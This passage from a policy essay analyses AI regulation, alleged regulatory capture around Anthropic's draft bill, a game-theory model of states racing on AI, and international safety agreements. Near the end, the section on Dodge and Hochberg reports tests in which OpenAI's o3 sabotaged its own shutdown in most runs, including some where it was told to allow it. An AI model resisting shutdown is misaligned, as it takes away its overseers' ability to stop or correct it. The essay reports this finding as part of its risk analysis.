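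The subscribers' complaint differs from capture because it doesn't involve a regulator. Competitors who agree to produce less usually want higher prices, and an agreement to train fewer models could also save each company a lot of money. Yet a sincere agreement to slow down for safety would look almost the same from outside, and executives praising one another's essays doesn't prove that they agreed on anything. If the case gets far enough for the court to order the release of the companies' internal messages, those could help show whether the executives colluded or were concerned about safety. Private discussions of prices and training budgets would support the complaint much more than discussions only of how to test models.

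### Voluntary promises and a leaked bill

On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei later said the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In early December, the White House set deadlines for six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

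Kayser-Bril would expect alarming speeches to lead to promises that nobody can enforce, as they did here. But the companies may have signed because there was no binding alternative. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Trump had dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress had mostly followed him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. If companies then cite the accord as a reason not to legislate, there will be much stronger grounds to suspect that they wanted voluntary rules all along.

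The best evidence for capture came in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains how hard the bill would have made it to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court, and the court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The bill required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, users and the public, but did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

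The government could have acted only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that laboratories could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators could also have certified themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

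Cheap audits would burden hardly anyone, so these provisions don't fit the usual picture of capture, in which expensive rules drive out small competitors. They do fit the weaker kind, because the draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois without letting the Commerce Department set its own safety standards. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei had called for mandatory testing and said that even more aggressive regulation might become necessary. The draft his company was circulating in private would have made such regulation difficult without another act of Congress.

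Anthropic says the text was never a full statement of its wishes. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had asked how the company's June proposals would look as a bill, and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include. He conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough". EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody puts an ideal law into a draft, but thinks a company that offers weak text as a starting point must be fairly comfortable with a weak result.

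Some of the draft's angriest critics fear catastrophe themselves. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Their anger is hard to explain if all talk of extinction serves the companies. The draft's provisions on company security and the dangers of automated AI research were also stronger than those in the main House bill, so Anthropic had not simply deleted everything that might cost it money.

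### The November plan

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a new outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing frontier development. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Sacks called them regulatory capture.

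Whether Sacks is right depends on how Congress writes the waiting period. If every company has to wait after each large improvement, all are delayed by about the same amount and the order of the race stays the same, which would suit Anthropic. If only the company at the frontier has to wait, it loses ground to its rivals. At the pace METR measured, a doubling every 3.6 months, a rival could lengthen the tasks its models complete by almost 80 percent (2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8) while the leader waited 90 days. A company that supported this version while it was ahead would be asking for a limit that clearly put it at a disadvantage.

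Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much. They can check the company's policy positions, but these are mixed evidence of its motives. In the summer, Anthropic declined to sign a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one, often at much lower cost than starting from scratch. A crackdown would protect Anthropic from imitators, but it would also slow the Chinese companies that Amodei regards as a danger. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

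### Three bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. This table, drawn mainly from Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compares them with Anthropic's October draft:

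| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | How the government could stop one | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | By winning a case in federal court | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | By blocking it, though without binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |
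| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | By refusing the approval it needs before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking its release | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The SAFE AI Act would be the most expensive for the leading companies. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which is the remedy Sacks prefers, but it also includes the government approvals he opposes. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Maloy is its only Republican backer, and most of its provisions would take 18 months to take effect. Amodei estimates that AI could be far more dangerous well before then.

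Congress has moved away from what a self-interested company would want. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed suspending state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The version they introduced in July still aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules, but its duties fell mainly on the largest developers rather than their small rivals. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Legislators also do not seem to have simply followed the companies' lead. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation", but he also cited social media as a warning against letting technology companies regulate themselves.

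This is evidence that warnings of catastrophe can lead to proposals that companies don't control. It is weaker evidence about what the companies wanted, and none of the bills is law. Capture often happens late, when lobbyists persuade a committee to raise a threshold or delay a deadline, so the most useful evidence will be the changes each company requests. If Anthropic supported the SAFE AI Act with its liability rules intact, that would be hard to explain with the theory of capture. Support for the FRONTIER Act alone would fit either account, because that bill requires less of the companies.

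### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Warnings about AI may also strengthen the government at the companies' expense. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

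The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's power to do this. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

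O'Sullivan argued that talk of superintelligence makes executives look indispensable, but it did not protect Anthropic's leadership. Few companies have done more than Anthropic to present AI as a matter of national survival, and the government invoked national security to punish it for setting conditions. This is closer to what Hobson and Corry expect, since they think emergency powers go to the strongest states. It also fits securitization theory, in which whoever declares a threat does not necessarily control the measures that follow.

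One dispute can't settle who gains from the warnings. This one was about how the military could use AI, not Anthropic's warnings about losing control, so the Pentagon might have acted the same way if Amodei had never mentioned extinction. Framing AI as a security issue may also have strengthened other companies, if OpenAI and Google gained contracts by accepting the government's terms. And although Anthropic suffered for its principles here, they concerned surveillance and weapons, so the dispute is only indirect evidence of what it would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

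The dispute suggests another explanation for the October draft. A company that the government has just punished has good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. That motive is self-interested, but it differs from wanting to burden rivals. It also reflects a reasonable worry about response risk, because an official who can stop a dangerous model can also threaten a company that has annoyed the president.

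The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt models almost immediately. Anthropic has demanded a court that owes the government no deference. That demand would look like an excuse for weak regulation if the Secretary used the power only where independent evaluators had also found a serious danger, and treated the president's friends and critics alike. It would have been right if the orders fell mainly on companies that had quarreled with the White House.

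## Whether rival states can treat AI as a common danger

Suppose two states must each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to build advanced AI or to hold back. If there were no danger of catastrophe, each would get a payoff of 3 if both held back and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 4 and the other would get 1. Each state therefore does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

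Suppose that any racing, by one state or both, brings a chance *p* of a catastrophe that leaves each state with −10 instead of its usual payoff. If its rival holds back, a state that races gets 4 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, which averages 4 − 14*p*. Holding back would give it 3. Racing is better only if 4 − 14*p* is more than 3, so *p* must be below 1/14, or about 7 percent.

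If the rival races, the danger exists whatever the state does. The state's average payoff is then 1 − 11*p* if it holds back and 2 − 12*p* if it races. Racing is better by 1 − *p*, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain (*p* = 1).

| What the states do | No danger | *p* = 2 percent | *p* = 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3.72 and 0.78 | 2.6 and −0.1 |
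| Both race | 2 each | 1.76 each | 0.8 each |

If the chance of catastrophe is below 7 percent, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Above 7 percent, mutual restraint is stable because neither state gains by breaking it. But mutual racing is stable too, because a state that stopped alone would face the same danger and lose the competition. Two governments could agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, know that they would both be better off holding back, and still race because each expected the other to.

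The greater the chance of catastrophe, the less confident a government needs to be that its rival will hold back. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* and the government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *r*, holding back is the better choice when *r* is above (1 − *p*)/13*p*. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the government must be about 69 percent sure of its rival, and at 20 percent only about 31 percent sure. Believing in the danger lowers the trust a government needs but doesn't give it a reason to trust its rival. Scientists who persuade both governments in private may therefore achieve little until each government learns that the other believes them too.

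### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each racer independently created a chance *p* of catastrophe, two would create a chance of 2*p* − *p*². If *p* were above 1/12 (about 8 percent), a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced, so mutual racing would no longer be stable. The pessimistic result fits a danger that somebody is bound to release whatever anyone else does, but it fits accidents less well, since two careless laboratories are presumably more dangerous than one.

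The payoffs matter almost as much. If a lead in AI brought lasting dominance, so that the only racer got 10 instead of 4, racing against a restrained rival would remain the better choice up to a 35 percent chance of catastrophe. If the loss from catastrophe were 100 instead of 10, the original threshold of 7 percent would fall to about 1 percent. People who agree about the probability of catastrophe may disagree about racing because they value victory or survival differently.

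The two governments also have to agree on how large the danger is. If Washington put the risk at 2 percent and Beijing put it at 20 percent, Washington would race whatever Beijing did. Beijing would expect this and race too, although it would much prefer that both held back.

Finally, the states choose only once, whereas real governments choose again every year, and each can threaten to resume racing if the other cheats. That threat can support restraint if cheating is visible and a year's lead is not decisive, but strategists who want to race usually deny that either condition holds.

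### The warnings since 2014

Sears's case study of AI begins in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. The national story soon had prominent supporters too. In 2017 China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In Sears's theory, such fear of a rival prevents the great powers from acting on a danger they share. In the game, warnings of a danger to humanity raise *p*, while talk of a race lowers *r* and makes victory look more valuable.

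Sears finished his dissertation in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then, the warnings concerned systems that nobody had built. Governments might have ignored them as far-fetched even if the United States and China had been on close terms, so it was impossible to tell whether rivalry caused the inaction. The years since are a better test, because officials now have incidents to examine as well as arguments. If disbelief was the main obstacle, cooperation should have become much easier by late 2026, but if it was rivalry, the great powers should still be avoiding any serious limit on themselves.

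In his thesis *Existential Risk*, Kalish (2025) compares the influence of the AI safety movement in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He treats the movement as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share knowledge and policy aims and whom governments may consult when unsure what to do. He finds that the movement had many features of a successful epistemic community but did not gain lasting influence in either country, and he too blames rivalry.

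The Biden administration was receptive to safety regulation at first. The experts then lost influence because of political divisions, pressure for deregulation and a renewed emphasis on deploying AI for strategic advantage. The Chinese government supported principles of AI ethics and gave some of the experts a role in its institutions, but it put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that governments can sideline even a well-organized body of experts when its advice conflicts with their ideas about power and competition.

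Kalish's argument fits the United States better than China. The Chinese government would presumably want chatbots to follow the party line even if it had no foreign rivals. The American change also resulted partly from an election in which AI was not the deciding issue. Because Kalish compares only two countries, and the outcome was the same in both, he cannot easily separate the effects of rivalry from those of domestic politics. A comparison with a country that has a large AI industry but no ambition to be a superpower would help.

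### The same words in three capitals

Governments may also fail to cooperate because they mean different things by "AI safety". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. These included the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of fifteen words along each text and recorded which terms appeared together more often than chance would predict. They then mapped the connections:

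| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most connections | "High risk" | "Risk" | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Terms at the center of the network | Conformity assessment, the bodies that carry it out | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labeling |
| Term most closely tied to "safety" | Health | Robustness | Stability |

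In Guo and Zhang's reading, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, much like a medical device. The United States treats it as a system that engineers should make reliable, with different rules for schools, employers and banks. China treats it as part of the country's infrastructure, which must not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability". Officials can understand one another, but a safety check designed for one country's concerns does not address another's. Passing a Chinese review of its political content, for example, would not prove to a European inspector that a chatbot was safe for patients.

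The evidence is uneven. As a fifteen-word window slides through a text one word at a time, a single mention of a word appears in fifteen windows. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in exactly fifteen, so it apparently occurs only once. The European link between safety and health is much firmer, with at least 65 mentions of health. Guo and Zhang also compared very different kinds of documents. A law about products will naturally discuss certificates, whereas a diplomatic initiative will not.

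They argue that rivalry alone cannot explain why the three systems differ, which seems right, since the EU and the United States are allies and their rules differ too. They also say that the governments are not competing over a single asset, but that does not follow, because two governments can define safety differently and still want the same chips.

Governments do not always need the same vocabulary to cooperate. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), matched closely except that the White House used its new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese government called it AI. A channel for reporting incidents requires much less agreement than a shared certificate, because both governments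 can recognize that an AI agent has broken into a power company even if they disagree about what a safe chatbot should say.

### Why early agreements are weak and late ones change little

Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that governments struggle to reach agreements about a technology both early in its development, because their interests conflict, and late, because of technological lock-in.

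At first, only a few countries can build or use a new technology. They get most of the benefits and would lose the most from restrictions, while other countries mainly face the harm. States with strong cyberwarfare abilities, for instance, are less keen on international controls than states without them. Governments also disagree about what an agreement would be worth, because early on nobody knows much about the risks or the profits. Both problems ease as the technology spreads and evidence accumulates, but by then the technology is entrenched.

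Rabitz uses synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, as an example of the early stage. A few industrialized countries and China do most of the research. Poorer countries have asked for access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has opposed rules that would burden its companies. The results include voluntary guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes and discussions that have produced few specific duties.

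Nuclear power is an example of the late stage. By 2024, reactors were running in 32 countries, and the safety rules had become stricter and more binding over the decades. Governments adopted two treaties, on early notification and emergency assistance, within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and a general safety convention followed in 1994. But Rabitz argues that the later treaties mostly turned existing guidelines into law. The weak rules that governments adopt first can therefore matter for a long time, because later negotiators build on them.

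These two cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. In the second, governments may have acted because the Chernobyl reactor exploded, rather than because their interests had gradually converged. Rabitz also has to estimate what a better agreement would have looked like, which nobody can observe.

AI may combine the problems of both stages. The most advanced systems still come mainly from two countries, while offices and armies elsewhere are already starting to depend on AI. But loss of control differs from Rabitz's usual cases in one hopeful way, because the country that built the system could not keep the benefits and leave the harm to others. Rabitz accepts that states can all gain from restraint when they all expect a technology to do more harm than good. In the game, that would correspond to a high enough *p*, though the states would still have to trust each other.

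### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states that signed that day (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration remained open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

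The text names loss of control as a risk. Policymakers, researchers and developers promise to work on a common way of evaluating advanced models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This last promise is fairly specific and covers the period before release, whose danger Kapoor and Narayanan admitted they had underestimated.

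Other promises are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, there are no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth. The published texts also differ slightly. Without verification, no government could know whether the others were keeping their promises. The French and Dutch versions include it among the tasks that need urgent results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

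The United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not join either. Rabitz's theory predicts roughly this pattern, in which countries with less of the technology want rules and countries that lead in it avoid them. The theory also fits an earlier appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed in September. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed the appeal.

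These absences are consistent with Sears's theory but don't prove it. A government might have stayed out because it distrusted a process led by France or disliked one clause. Rivalry between states also doesn't easily explain why Google and Meta stayed away while other American companies signed. The United States and China had agreed on their own dialogue only six weeks earlier, so they were willing to discuss the danger with each other.

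### The Secretary-General's appeal

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

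Guterres's job comes as close as any to speaking for humanity, but he cannot require a state to do anything. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution. His term ends on December 31, 2026, so a successor will have to press for most of the work.

The summit in Barbados also showed that a common danger does not remove other disagreements. Participants supported an international effort to keep advanced models under human control and asked for shared regional pools of chips so that poorer countries could use AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Rabitz would expect such demands from countries with little of the technology. These demands could help an agreement if rich countries offered computing power in return for inspections, or delay one while countries bargained over chips.

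Guterres also pointed to a new scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence. The panel could reduce the uncertainty that Rabitz describes and might bring two governments' estimates of *p* closer together. It would help less with *r*, because a government can learn that a danger is real without learning what its rival is building in secret.

### The case against an agreement with China

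Some strategists think the United States should avoid such agreements. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favors controls because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect American courts to make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. An agreement with equal terms would therefore slow only the United States. They compare such an agreement to the Treaty of Versailles, whose limits Germany broke without serious consequences, and also point to Soviet violations during the Cold War.

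They also doubt that anyone could verify an agreement, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. They argue that the United States and its allies, instead of negotiating, should deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, cloud computing and skilled workers. They cite estimates that control over such inputs would lose half its effect in five to ten years, and they want the United States to move "as quickly as possible" in the meantime.

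The point about unequal enforcement is strong, because a large American company would have trouble hiding a violation from its employees, the press and the courts, while outsiders have far less access to a Chinese one. A treaty should not depend on Beijing's word. But the history is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites, although Washington later accused Russia of breaking the treaty.

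Dodge and Hochberg's remedy, denying chips to China, also needs some of the verification they think impossible. They want to control even the chips that have already left allied hands, which requires knowing where those chips are. If governments can track chips well enough to deny them to China, they may be able to count them well enough to support a limit. Denial will fail too if smugglers can defeat the tracking, and Dodge and Hochberg describe such smuggling. One advantage of denial is that the allies can enforce much of it at home, without access to Chinese data centers.

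Dodge and Hochberg accept that AI systems may resist control, which creates a larger difficulty for their argument. They cite tests from May 2025 in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They say that such models are developing "a mind of their own". Denying chips to China would not protect Americans from an American system that nobody could stop. In the simple game, a government that is sure its rival will cheat should race. But if each racer adds its own danger and the chance of catastrophe is high enough, that government does better to hold back. Dodge and Hochberg never say how high they think that chance is.

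Their argument is strongest against a treaty that caps how advanced AI may become, because a successful cheat could gain a great deal. It is much weaker against an agreement to report incidents, because a country that concealed an accident would gain some secrecy but hardly a decisive lead. The American and Chinese governments have chosen this smaller kind of agreement. They held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and then agreed to the incident channel and another round in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued its working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

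The channel is unlikely to end the rivalry. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, predicts that technical cooperation on AI could continue indefinitely alongside strategic competition without changing it, much as Europe's purchases of Russian gas did not change Moscow's view of NATO. Engineers who solve problems together may come to trust one another while their leaders still see the other country as an enemy. But a warning can be useful even between enemies. If Beijing learned within an hour that an American company's agents were spreading across foreign networks, it could disconnect its power stations and would have less reason to mistake the intrusion for an attack.
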